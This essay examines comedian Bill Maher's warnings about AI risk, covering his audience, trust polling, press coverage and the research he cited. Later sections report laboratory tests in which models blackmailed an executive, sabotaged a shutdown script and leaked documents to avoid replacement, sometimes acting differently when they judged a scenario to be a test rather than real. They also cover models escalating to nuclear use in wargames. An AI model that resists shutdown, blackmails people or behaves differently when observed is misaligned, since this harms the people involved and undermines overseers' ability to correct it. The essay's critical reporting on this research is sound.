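# Bill Maher's influence on public perception of AI risk

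## What has Bill Maher told his audience about AI?

Bill Maher is an American comedian who has hosted *Real Time with Bill Maher*, a weekly political talk and comedy programme on the cable channel HBO, since 2003. He began discussing artificial intelligence on the show in 2023, as one topic among dozens, and in April 2026 he called for the whole field to shut down until people understand what they are building. HBO broadcast his first special in 1989, and Icon Vs. Icon's *Real Time with Bill Maher Guest Lineup Revealed for Friday October 13th* (2023) counted twelve specials. He won the Mark Twain Prize for American Humor in 2026, according to Bonilla's *Jon Karl Repeatedly Changes the Subject as Bill Maher Denounces DSA-Dem Socialism* (2026).

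*Real Time* airs on Friday nights and lasts about an hour. According to Icon Vs. Icon's *Real Time with Bill Maher March 20 2026* (2026), an episode has an opening monologue, a one-on-one interview, a panel discussion and a closing segment of "New Rules", in that order. Maher had already turned the rules into a book by the time of Fresh Air's *Political Satirist Bill Maher's New Rules* (2005). The last New Rule of the night is a scripted commentary of eight or nine minutes, which Maher delivers alone and HBO also releases online as a separate clip. These commentaries are a better guide to what Maher wants viewers to believe than his interviews, where the guest makes most of the claims and Maher can doubt them or change the subject.

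Maher's commentary of April 2026 went online under the title "P(doom)", which is also the heading of a short outline of it, 2memes-place's *P(doom)* (2026). The term is half-joking shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who worry about this risk usually fear that developers will build a system more capable than people, that its goals will differ from the ones they meant to give it, and that nobody will then be able to correct it or switch it off. Losing jobs to software is a harm of a different order, because a society can recover from it. P(doom) is a judgement, since there are no past cases from which to calculate it, and two well-informed people can put it at 1% and at 50%.

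### Questions for guests, January 2023 to March 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Maher joked about it in his season opener on 20 January 2023: "This is not even me. I'm not even here." InsideHook, a lifestyle site whose weekly recaps cover most of his AI segments, mentioned the line alongside his jabs at cryptocurrency.

Maher's first substantial conversation about AI was with Elon Musk, on 28 April 2023 according to the episode list in Streamline's *Real Time with Bill Maher*. InsideHook's *Elon Musk Visited “Real Time” To Talk AI and Social Media* reports that the two men spent most of a long interview agreeing about "wokeness" before Musk argued that if AI is a potential danger to the public, a regulatory body should watch the companies so that they do not cut corners. The recap presents AI as a point of agreement between the two, but Musk made the proposal.

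A television writers' strike kept *Real Time* off the air for the next five months. On 13 October, two weeks after the show returned, Maher interviewed Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist who co-founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. Harris became his regular guest on AI.

By March 2024 Maher was bringing up the danger himself. His panel that week, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna and the Republican congresswoman Nancy Mace, had both voted against a bill to force the sale or ban of TikTok, and they wanted to talk about free speech. Maher interrupted them. InsideHook's *Bill Maher and Guests Addressed TikTok Bans, Partisan Divides and AI* (2024) quotes him as saying, "I'm so much more concerned about AI." MEAWW's *‘Jobs disappearing’* (2024) quotes his next remarks at greater length. Khanna had predicted that an AI entrepreneur would become the country's first trillionaire,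 and Maher found that frightening. He then cited a warning, which he attributed to the US State Department, that AI could in the worst case pose "an extinction-level threat". He also complained about glitches, saying the "tech bros" should have worked out the bugs before releasing the technology. "It's like an arms race and we're the guinea pigs," he said. He covered concentrated wealth, human extinction and faulty products in well under a minute, without distinguishing their scale.

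Maher interviewed Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expects people to merge with AI, in the week of the June 2024 presidential debate. He opened by joking that he had only ever thought about AI because of a Spielberg film he disliked, though he had already discussed it in March. His questions were good. According to InsideHook's account, he asked what would happen to jobs, and when Kurzweil said new ones would appear, he asked which; Kurzweil named none. Maher also raised "grey goo", a hypothetical swarm of tiny self-copying machines that consumes everything around it. Kurzweil replied that nuclear weapons were also a threat and had not destroyed the world. Maher pointed out that AI has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back for fear of retaliation. That is a real reason the nuclear precedent might not be reassuring, and probably the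 most careful point he made about AI before 2026. He made it as an interviewer, though, and ended warmly, saying he hoped to have Kurzweil back in twenty years.

In 2025 Maher mostly used AI for comedy about social behavior. His New Rule of 14 February, described in Why Evolution Is True's *Bill Maher's Latest Rule* (2025), was about women who role-play romances with chatbots. On 9 May he discussed AI's factual errors with the Republican congressman Mike Lawler and the Democratic strategist Donna Brazile. Lawler told a story about a television host who wished him a happy Hanukkah because ChatGPT had wrongly identified him as Jewish. Maher joked that the robots were going to fight back and that he no longer even swore at his car. He then added a reassurance, "We can still unplug them," which is quoted in InsideHook's *"Real Time With Bill Maher" Covered AI Hallucinations and Robot Uprisings*.

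Within weeks, that line became harder to deliver because of laboratory tests in which researchers put a model in an invented situation to see what it does. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had, in some trials, sabotaged a script meant to turn it off. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test in which Claude controlled an email account at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. Claude wrote to the executive and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers and found that others would blackmail too. A reader later copied a passage reporting this finding under Why Evolution Is True's *Bill Maher’s new rule* (2026).

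Harris brought this news to *Real Time* on 1 August 2025. He used the term "AI uncontrollability" for models trying to preserve themselves under threat, and said the cause was the nature of AI, not any one company. "This has been in every movie since I was a teenager!" Maher answered, according to InsideHook's *Bill Maher Returned From Summer Break With AI On His Mind*. Maher treated the finding as something everyone should have seen coming, and added his own worry that "some people's brains will atrophy". They also discussed the race with China, which Harris thought would be won by whichever country governed the technology better.

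A week later, on 8 August, Maher's closing commentary was about vanity, with chatbots that flatter their users as the newest example. (InsideHook's *Bill Maher and Guests Talked Caitlin Clark and AI Flattery* names the guests that Streamline's *Real Time with Bill Maher* lists for that date in 2025.) He did not return to the previous week's topics. He complained that chatbots answer even stupid questions with "great question". Fox News' *Bill Maher slams AI for 'a-- kissing' its human users* quoted him at length on fitness apps and cash machines that congratulate their users, on Americans' need for praise, and on young people who prefer a worshipful AI companion to a partner with needs of their own.

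Harris returned on 20 March 2026 for a much darker conversation. According to InsideHook's *Bill Maher Discussed AI and the "Anti-Human Future"*, Harris described an economy in which five companies hold all the wealth and governments lose their reason to invest in people, because output no longer depends on human labour. He and Maher discussed a study that found AI more likely than humans to start a nuclear war. They asked whether anyone in the studio was comfortable with where the technology was heading, and no one was. Harris wanted the public to know more about the technology, and he wanted international limits on certain kinds of AI and much more regulation. Four weeks later, Maher made the case without a guest.

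### The commentary of 17 April 2026

According to TV Insider's *Bill Maher Takes Bold Stance on AI With Dire Warning*, Maher began by saying that when the people making AI are scared of it, it is time to "shut the whole thing down" until someone can work out what is going on. The rest of his remarks gave reasons for this demand.

Maher was responding to Claude Mythos, a new model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. According to LateNighter (2026), Maher objected that a model that can find the holes also knows "how to do the hacking", and he described the forty or so big companies receiving it, including Apple, Amazon and J.P. Morgan, as "you know, the good guys". Law Bytes (2026), a Canadian podcast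 on technology law, also treated the model as major news, giving it an episode that same week and describing governments racing to meet Anthropic.

Maher then said that AI programs are geniuses and "they're also psychopaths". As evidence, he said they choose nuclear weapons in war games far more often than human players do. He attributed this to their having no conscience and nothing to make them hesitate. The longest quotations are in TheWrap's *Bill Maher Slams Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Other Tech Leaders*.

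Maher weighed AI's benefits against the danger and found them trivial. He had expected a cure for cancer by now, but the public got software that writes emails and produces obscene pictures of cartoon characters. InsideHook's *Bill Maher on AI* quotes him describing this as "selling your humanity for bar tricks." This is the weakest part of his argument, since it judges a technology by its silliest uses.

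Maher then turned to the executives. He said the people who run AI are "like five guys" who between them could not read a social cue, and that he would not trust them near a mixed drink, let alone with his personal data. He called them sociopaths, joked about the autism spectrum, and said that they were being allowed to "roll the dice on species extinction". The insults about their social skills are irrelevant to his serious complaint about power, which is that a few unelected people are taking a risk on behalf of everybody.

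Maher then moved from the men's character to their fears, using the same men as witnesses. He cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist often called the godfather of AI. He said that Musk, whose picture had just appeared among the untrustworthy five, had "been the smartest" on this subject, and quoted him as saying that AI "scares the hell out of me". Treating the men as both untrustworthy and credible is awkward but not quite a contradiction. A witness who testifies against his own interest can be believable without being likeable, and Maher's opening line depends on this.

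In the same passage, Maher said, "We're f–king around with a 20% chance of extinction," and compared that chance with the odds of Donald Trump beating Hillary Clinton in 2016. The figure is the top of the range given by Hinton, who has put the probability, or P(doom), at 10 to 20%. The comparison is good rhetoric because Maher's viewers remember an outcome with roughly those odds happening.

Near the end, according to the time stamps in 2memes-place's outline, Maher mocked the idea that people can simply unplug AI, a line he had used himself eleven months earlier. He also brought up models that resort to blackmail to protect themselves.

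Maher wrote on X the next day that he had thought of giving the whole commentary "without any jokes, something I've never done here in 23 years", to impress on people how different this issue felt from any other he had covered. He kept the jokes. The accounts of the commentary include nothing about who would order the shutdown he demanded, which systems it would cover, or how anyone would know when to start again.

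### After April

Maher was still worried about AI after the news about Mythos had passed. On his podcast, *Club Random*, he told the actor Lisa Kudrow that AI was "more dire than anything", including Trump and nuclear weapons. TheWrap's *Bill Maher Explains His Fears Surrounding AI* reports that he spoke of the joke-free version as a plan from two weeks earlier, which would put the recording around the start of May. He repeated Hinton's range, correctly this time, and Musk's line about being scared. He also conceded more about AI's benefits than he had on television, saying it would probably cure him of some terrible disease within a few years. The year after that, he said, the robots would "nuke the world", having calculated that people were the problem. Kudrow suggested keeping AI as a tool under human supervision, but Maher went on to the catastrophe without taking up her suggestion.

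Yet his next New Rule on AI, on 5 June 2026, was about college graduates. He said that only about 35% of them find work in their field and that they have let ChatGPT do their learning for them. He acknowledged that everyone wants AI to solve medical mysteries, but said hardly anyone uses it for anything that ambitious. For ordinary users, he called it "a lobotomy with a monthly fee". He told the graduates to "fight for humans" and make sure that machines do not replace them completely. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who posts these commentaries on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, wrote in *Bill Maher’s New Rule* (2026) that he could not work out what that fight would involve and thought the serious message "got lost in the persiflage".

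Between 2023 and 2026, Maher's role changed but his worries barely did. He went from asking guests about AI to arguing about it himself, and from joking about the off switch to demanding that the industry stop. By 2025 he had already raised job loss, mental decline and extinction, and in June 2026 he was still mixing them together. He called the graduates' predicament an "existential issue", though most of what he described was unemployment and ignorance. A viewer could come away from these segments sure that AI is bad but unsure whether the danger is mental decline or extinction, so someone who agrees with Maher about AI may be thinking of its effect on homework rather than the risk of extinction.

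### Where the warnings came from

Almost none of what Maher has told his audience about AI originated with him. In February 2023, two months before the Musk interview, John Oliver devoted an episode of his own HBO show to AI and was already joking that everyone was suddenly talking about it (Scraps from the Loft, *Artificial Intelligence Last Week Tonight with John Oliver Transcript*). In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, and Geo News' *Elon Musk reiterates AI regulation, suggests institution for oversight* (2023) presented his appearance on *Real Time* as part of the same campaign. In May, while *Real Time* was off the air, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement, signed by Hinton and Altman among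 others, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Harris has said that people inside the major AI laboratories called him in January 2023 to warn of an arms race, according to The Singju Post. He and his co-founder Aza Raskin turned the warning into a talk, "The AI Dilemma", which they gave at a conference at sea in May, according to Summit's *Center for Humane Technology Co-Founders Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin* (2023), and then at Aspen. Aspen Ideas Festival's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) describes the talk's purpose as closing the gap between what the public hears and what people inside the laboratories say.

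They had already appeared on network television that spring, in an NBC interview excerpted in *Video Link*. Raskin cited a survey in which nearly half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He asked the presenter, Lester Holt, to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half its engineers said there was a 10% chance of a crash. Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!" Three years later, Maher made the same point with a comparison to the 2016 election.

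Maher clearly drew on Musk and probably on Harris, both guests on his show. He used Musk as an example of an insider who fears AI, quoting remarks made long before ChatGPT. Musk had called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation in 2017 and said in 2018 that it scared him. Harris had discussed self-preserving models with Maher in August 2025 and the nuclear study in March 2026. Both subjects appeared in the April commentary, though Maher's writers could have found either in the news. Calls to stop also predated the commentary. TheWrap noted in its report on Maher that the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt had asked in October 2025 for work on superintelligence to halt until it could meet safety standards.

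Maher added contempt for the executives and went further than the people he relied on, demanding that all AI be shut down for as long as necessary. Musk had told him AI needed a regulator, Harris had asked for treaties and rules, and the 2023 letter had called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems.

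## Who heard the warnings, and how did they respond?

In recent years, between 500,000 and 800,000 people have watched *Real Time* on HBO on an ordinary Friday. There are no published audience figures for the 17 April 2026 commentary, on television or online, so any estimate of its reach has to start from other episodes.

### How many people watch

*Real Time*'s HBO audience has shrunk a great deal. The show averaged almost 1.9 million viewers in early 2018. Fox News put its average for February and early March 2023, shortly before the Musk interview, at 782,000. Cracked's *Bill Maher’s Audience Is Almost Exactly the Same Size As Wyoming’s Population* reported 607,000 for one episode that autumn. Maher still led HBO that week, with more than 150,000 viewers over *The Gilded Age*, while John Oliver drew 418,000. About 700,000 people watched the March 2024 episode in which Maher said AI worried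 him more than TikTok did, and 528,000 watched the February 2025 episode with his commentary about chatbot romances.

These figures appear to cover only the HBO channel, but the show also streams on HBO Max. *REAL TIME WITH BILL MAHER Renewed Through 2028*, the announcement of two more seasons by HBO's parent company, Warner Bros. Discovery, credits the show with "continued audience growth". That could be true if streaming has grown faster than the channel has declined, but the public numbers don't show whether it has. President Trump, by contrast, accused Maher of "low ratings" in June 2026, according to *Bill Maher Claps Back at Trump’s ‘Fake Laughing Machine’ Accusation* (Ray, 2026). His criticism has some basis when Maher's audience is compared with its size in 2018, but much less when the show is compared with the rest of HBO.

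CNN, which belongs to the same company, repeats the show on Saturday nights. One repeat in April 2025 drew 900,000 viewers, according to LateNighter's *Real Time With Bill Maher Repeat Tops CNN’s Weekly Ratings*, making it CNN's most-watched prime-time programme of the week. In the same slot, MSNBC drew 390,000 viewers and Fox News drew 1.5 million. The night was unusual, because Maher had spent twelve minutes of that episode describing his dinner with Trump, and no repeat since 1 March had drawn as many viewers. A reader commented under the report that CNN removes entire segments to make room for commercials. If so, Saturday viewers may have missed some of the commentaries.

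It is unclear whether CNN viewers could have seen Maher's first AI interviews. LateNighter's ratings report dates CNN's Saturday repeats of *Real Time* from March 2023, but LateNighter's *HBO Renews Real Time With Bill Maher Through 2028* says they started after Maher's previous contract renewal, in 2024. If the later date is right, the repeats began too late to include the 2023 interviews with Musk and Harris. CNN was certainly showing "Overtime", Maher's short conversation with his guests after the main programme, and Fox News reported an average of 368,000 viewers for it in early 2023.

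Online viewing may matter more than any of this. In March 2026, three weeks before the AI commentary, Maher's New Rule about UFOs passed 520,000 views on YouTube in under two days, a number Coyne recorded in Why Evolution Is True's *Bill Maher's latest "new rule"* (2026). If the AI commentary did about as well, its first-weekend views on YouTube alone would have roughly matched the size of a typical HBO audience. That is a guess from one clip on a different subject, and a view doesn't mean that someone watched all eight minutes. Maher also posted the AI commentary on X, but there is no dated view count for that copy either.

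Maher's regular audience is small for a country of more than 300 million people, and far more people know his name than watch his programme. YouGov's *Bill Maher*, an undated summary of its surveys, reports that 83% of Americans recognise him. Most of them cannot be regular viewers. They know him from clips, headlines and three decades on television, and their opinion of him affects how they respond to a warning they hear secondhand.

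### Who trusts him

The best evidence on trust is a December 2023 WPA Intelligence poll of 1,000 registered voters, in which Maher came first among eight media personalities. The first three columns below come from Mediaite's *POLL*. The last column, trust minus distrust, comes from The Daily Wire's *Ben Shapiro The Most Trusted Major Right-Wing Media Personality*.

| | Recognise the name | Trust him, all voters | Trust him, those who know him | Net trust |
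|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Maher | 77% | 40% | 52% | +3 |
| Joe Rogan | 80% | 36% | 45% | −7 |
| Tucker Carlson | 81% | 35% | 43% | −11 |
| Jake Tapper | 53% | 23% | 44% | −8 |

Chance could account for much of Maher's four-point lead over the podcaster Joe Rogan, because each figure in the poll has a margin of error of 3.1 points. The net scores are more informative. Maher was trusted by 40% and had a net score of +3, so about 37% distrusted him. More voters distrusted than trusted each of the other three people in the table.

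Neither report gives a full breakdown by party. Magzter's *THE LAST LIBERAL*, a Reason magazine profile, adds that Maher had the highest rating of the group among political independents, which is the closest thing to evidence that contrarians trust him. YouGov's ratings are slightly more favorable, with 35% of people liking him, 26% disliking him and 21% neutral, but they don't measure whether people believe him.

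The results of such polls also depend heavily on wording. In 2025 Morning Consult asked Americans whether they trusted various hosts "a lot" or "some", and 53% chose one of those answers for Rogan, compared with 36% in the WPA poll. LateNighter's *Survey* reports 51% for Oliver on the same question and gives no figure for Maher. Maher's 40% and Oliver's 51% come from differently worded questions, so they don't show that viewers trust Oliver more.

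Trust across party lines might matter for a warning about AI because most people cannot check the technical claims and have to judge whether the speaker is honest or has an agenda. A Democrat can easily dismiss the warning when it comes from Carlson, as can a Republican when it comes from Tapper. Both have less reason to dismiss Maher, since he attacks both parties. HBO promotes him on this basis. Its publicity for one episode, reproduced in The Futon Critic's *REAL TIME WITH BILL MAHER August 14 Episode Lineup* (2026), quotes Mediaite's remark that both Fox and MS NOW regularly cite him "in a positive light".

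These polls measured trust in Maher as a media figure, and someone may trust him to be candid about politicians without thinking he knows anything about neural networks. The WPA poll is also three years old and predates Maher's dinners with the president, so it may not reflect current views of him.

### The dinners with Trump

Maher and Trump had traded insults for years when the musician Kid Rock arranged for them to meet at the White House in the spring of 2025. Maher told viewers he found it hard to reconcile the gracious man at dinner with the president he saw on television. On the same episode, the journalist Josh Rogin suggested that proximity to Trump had swayed Maher, who angrily denied it.

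Liberals reacted badly to Maher's description of Trump. One reader of LateNighter's report on the CNN repeat wrote that Maher had made "a monster sound human" and that "we won't be watching anytime soon or ever", and two others agreed. Another, who claimed to be a big fan, replied that Maher was worth watching because he was willing to talk with everyone. Fellow comedians also criticized him, and The Daily Beast's *HBO Gives Bill Maher Big Boost Ahead of Netflix Takeover* quotes Marc Maron calling him "desperate". In Fox News' *Bill Maher calls people who stopped watching his show after his dinner*, Maher says "the left got very mad at me" for describing Trump accurately. He adds that Trump still texts him to complain that Maher belongs to "the lunatic left".

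Maher had a second dinner with Trump in October 2026, and the anger returned. Redmond (2026), in *Bill Maher Got Thrown Under the Bus and It's Pretty Great*, mocked him for bragging about the dinner and then giving Karoline Leavitt, Trump's former press secretary, "the most softball of softball interviews". Christy (2026), in *Maher Tells Trump Meeting Critics 'F\*\*\* You', Triggers Liberals With Leavitt Interview*, enjoyed the spectacle on the conservative site NewsBusters and pointed out that Maher had also listed several things on which he still opposed the president. Trump was not satisfied and attacked Maher in a 1,300-word post. Hours later, Maher called Trump "way less" of a threat than liberals think, according to Welch (2026), in *Bill Maher Says Trump Is 'Way Less' of a Threat*.

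No available poll compares liberals' opinion of Maher before and after either dinner, so it is unknown how many stopped trusting him. Some probably did, but the evidence is a set of angry comments, some hostile colleagues and Maher's own complaint. This matters for his AI warning because he had said in the spring that AI was a more dire threat than Trump, and a liberal who thinks Maher has gone soft on the president can easily take that comparison as another way of excusing Trump.

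### How the press passed on the April commentary

A news aggregator listed 45 articles about the commentary of 17 April, but that number exaggerates how much reporting there was. The original accounts that can be identified came from four outlets, TheWrap, TV Insider, LateNighter and InsideHook. Hollywood Entertainment News republished TV Insider's article word for word, headline included, so a count of links includes that article twice. It is unclear how many of the others were copies.

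All four are entertainment or lifestyle outlets, and each emphasized something different. TheWrap presented the segment as an attack on the industry's leaders, and its headline included Altman, Zuckerberg and Maher's joke that such men are "practically robots themselves". TV Insider called the segment a "dire warning" and ended by asking readers what they thought of AI. LateNighter led with Maher's idea of dropping the jokes, then concentrated on hacking and on the question of what the developers' plan had been, which Maher compared to "getting the cat high" to see what happens. InsideHook focused most on the trade of humanity for trivial conveniences.

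People who only read about the segment had perhaps an even chance of learning that it was about human extinction. TheWrap and TV Insider reported the demand for a shutdown and the 20% chance of extinction. LateNighter and InsideHook left out both, and InsideHook did not mention extinction at all. None of the four mentioned the models that resorted to blackmail. LateNighter did embed the full clip, so its readers could hear what the article left out.

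Conservative outlets use Maher differently. Fox News writes about him often, and its stories link to headlines about his complaints about trigger warnings in colleges and his advice that Democrats tell celebrities to be quiet. Its article on his August 2025 chatbot commentary similarly presented chatbots' flattery as a symptom of Americans' need for praise, a cultural grievance its readers already share. Extinction is harder to present as a cultural grievance. A few articles are limited evidence, but they suggest that conservatives who know Maher through clips are more likely to have seen his complaints about weak-minded chatbot users than his warning about losing control of AI.

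Musk's admirers were quicker and more selective. At 11:27 p.m. Eastern time on 17 April, about half an hour after the episode ended, Sawyer Merritt, who posts Tesla news on X, posted a clip in which Maher calls Musk the smartest on this subject. He also linked to the full commentary. BASENOR's *Elon Musk on AI Existential Risk* (2026), on the blog of a company that sells Tesla accessories, reported Merritt's posts as news that Maher had endorsed Musk's view of AI risk on national television. It rated the impact on Tesla owners as "medium-term" and linked to the company's accessories. The article acknowledges the tension in Musk's warning about AI while building it. It includes Maher's compliment to Musk and an argument for regulation, but leaves out Maher's call to shut AI down and his description of the executives, with Musk's picture on the screen, as sociopaths.

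### What viewers and readers made of it

Everything known about how people responded to the AI segments comes from those who chose to speak, namely reviewers, guests, and readers who left comments. Their responses show which parts of the message people picked up and what objections they had. They cannot show how common any reaction was, because people with mild opinions seldom write comments, or whether anyone changed their mind, because nobody recorded what the commenters thought beforehand.

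The fullest record of responses comes from skeptics. Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True, shares its title with his book defending evolution against creationism, and many of its regular readers are scientists, doctors or academics. They might be expected to enjoy Maher, and they are also in the habit of asking for evidence. In April, Coyne wrote on the blog that Maher gave AI "overly short shrift" and neglected the productive things it can do. He noted Maher's claim that AI could drive humanity extinct but didn't say whether he believed it himself.

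Maher's readers mostly argued about how useful AI is. One, a 75-year-old student, wondered whether Maher had ever tried the technology. The student wrote that a year with Google's Gemini "couldn't be further from his doomsday narrative". It had helped the student build a website, write code, make maps, and repair a microwave, a dishwasher and a bathroom scale. The student also cited AlphaFold, the protein-structure system whose developers won a Nobel Prize, but another reader disputed whether it had discovered anything. Others mentioned a doctor who uses AI to search existing drugs for overlooked cures, and a dog whose cancer AI had supposedly helped to treat.

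These are good replies to Maher's claim that AI produces only bar tricks. They do not answer his claim that it is dangerous, because a system can be excellent at explaining how to fix a dishwasher even if nobody knows how to control it. Maher made the two claims easy to confuse by basing part of his case on how little AI had achieved, which gave readers who knew that part was wrong a reason to doubt the rest.

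One commenter did take up the danger, worrying that fake videos could rewrite history and then quoting Anthropic's finding about blackmail. Another asked how a program could blackmail anyone, and a reply quoted Anthropic's description of the experiment at length. This is the only clear case in the thread of readers following Maher's subject back to the research, and they learned more about the test from each other than from anything Coyne had written. Elsewhere in the thread, commenters discussed a guaranteed income for people who lose their jobs and whether it is wise to be polite to chatbots in case they take over. No one discussed the 20% estimate or the call for a shutdown.

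Readers of Why Evolution Is True reacted differently in June, after Maher's commentary on college graduates. They largely shared his worry about students, and several had seen the problem at work. A teacher of medical students and residents wrote that "AI is absolutely ruining them", because they ask a chatbot basic questions about patient care without knowing enough to ask the right ones. A genetics instructor left the room a few times during a final exam and found that seven of the fifteen students had used their phones to get answers; all seven got a zero. Another reader defended AI's promise for designing drugs but agreed that it was harming education. There was some disagreement over Maher's appeal to the young, which one reader called "passing the buck". Another answered that adults had clearly failed to fix things themselves.

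The two threads probably drew many of the same people, and the readers agreed with Maher most readily about harm they had seen happen. That is a reasonable habit for skeptics, but it puts a warning about human extinction at a disadvantage because nobody can report having seen one.

Evidence about liberals and contrarians is thinner, partly because few commenters state their politics. In March 2024, MEAWW reported that the internet agreed with Maher about AI, based on five comments that it said it could not confirm. Two commenters clearly agreed, writing "For once I agree with him" and "Correct." Of the others, one said that TikTok and AI both needed attention, one predicted that nobody would care until AI hurt them, and one wrote about jobs. The commenter who wrote "for once" usually disagrees with Maher but made an exception for AI, as one would expect if his warning could persuade people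 across political lines. However, this is one anonymous remark, and it does not reveal which side the commenter was on.

The only reader to comment under LateNighter's report on the April commentary didn't mention AI, and wrote that it had been a long time since "Bunghole Bill Maher" said anything funny. A reader who may well be the same person had used that nickname on the site a year earlier, in a tirade about the Trump dinner.

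Tobias Carroll, who reviews the show for InsideHook, was more receptive. He found Maher's alarm about Claude Mythos understandable and wrote that not all of Maher's criticisms of technology "cut this deeply", but this one did. His review also shows that the guests had little chance to respond, because Maher gave his AI commentary after the panel discussion. The panel included Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, and Rahm Emanuel, a Democrat who may run for president, and they discussed Iran, arms sales to Israel and a congressman's resignation. Both men have experience in government, but there is no record of what either thought of Maher's demand to shut down the industry.

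The studio audience is also a poor gauge of public opinion. When Harris appeared in March 2026, no one in the audience professed to be comfortable with AI's direction, but he and Maher had just spent an interview explaining why people should not be. Trump has claimed that the show's laughter comes from a machine. On 5 June, the same night as his commentary about graduates, Maher answered by asking for a shot of the audience. The audience is real, but it came to see Maher, and people can laugh at a joke about Zuckerberg without holding any view about extinction.

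Lisa Kudrow mostly agreed with Maher when she appeared on his podcast. She said that people had built AI without really knowing what it is or how to put guardrails on it. When he cited Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction, she replied, "That's possible," according to TheWrap. When he then quoted Musk's fear, she said she knew about it and asked, "But what are you going to do?"

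## Did he describe the tests and expert warnings fairly?

Most of what Maher told viewers in April 2026 came from real research and warnings, but he usually left out the conditions attached to them. His claim that AI chooses nuclear weapons far more often than people do went beyond the evidence.

### Blackmail

Maher's remark about models that use blackmail to protect themselves matches Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a June 2025 study in which models read an invented company's email. In the main version, the researchers told each model to promote American interests, and the model then learned from the emails that the company was dropping that goal and replacing it with a model that had different goals. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 15% of the time. Meta's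 Llama 4 Maverick never did, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

The researchers designed the scenario to make the model choose between blackmail and failure. They wrote emails implying that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. They also kept revising the prompts to make two of the Claude models more likely to misbehave. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Anthropic acknowledged that the story was artificial and that placing the important facts side by side may have nudged models into using them. At the time, it knew of no such case outside the laboratory. The press accounts of Maher's commentary include none of these details.

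"To protect themselves" is also only part of the explanation. When the researchers threatened models with replacement but gave them no goal to defend, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed 86% of the time, while GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero. In a different scenario, the researchers assured all 16 models that they would not be shut down. Every model still leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival company at least occasionally, because the rival shared its assigned goal. A model can therefore act against the company using it even when it faces no threat, which is arguably more worrying than what Maher described.

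Maher could have strengthened his case with two other results. When Claude Opus 4 was told not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% but was still 37%. The researchers also asked the model to decide first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Anthropic warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior, but this result makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting.

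### Nuclear weapons

The war-game study that Maher and Tristan Harris discussed in March 2026 was probably *AI Arms and Influence*, published a month earlier by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose from a list of actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

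These results are alarming, but no humans played. Payne compared the results with history, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and he acknowledged that this record may be too short, or owe too much to luck, to show how people behave under enough pressure. Maher's phrase "far more than humans do" therefore sounds as if humans had been tested too.

The 95% figure is also easy to misread because it counts games rather than individual choices. The games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices per game. If every choice had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96% of games would include at least one. Choices in a crisis are not independent, but the calculation shows how an option that models seldom pick on any given turn can appear in almost every game. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*,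 a critique on the forum LessWrong, even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its actions.

The same critique objects to the way Payne simulated accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, even just a threat, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more aggressive one. These accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Payne reported this openly, but it means that only Gemini deliberately started an all-out nuclear war, and only once.

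In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts and three older OpenAI models the same wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts, and two were more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets. But all three were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. The game had no nuclear options, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

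In August 2026, after Maher's commentary, Jensen and colleagues gave eight models nuclear dilemmas and got much less escalatory answers than Payne had. In questions about escalating a crisis, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. Gemini chose actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. These were single questions, without an opponent or the prospect of losing, so the results don't refute Payne's, but they do suggest that the setting matters a great deal. It also mattered in Payne's games, where GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

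Maher explained the models' behavior by saying that they "can only calculate" and have no conscience. Payne considered a similar explanation, that models may lack the fear that helps to restrain people. Lamparth and colleagues cite older research on American war games in which replacing human players with computers led to more nuclear use. But people also calculate when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) found that senior American officials declined to launch them in Cold War exercises for reasons that included fear of retaliation, worry about their reputations and a belief that conventional weapons would work better, none of which requires a conscience.

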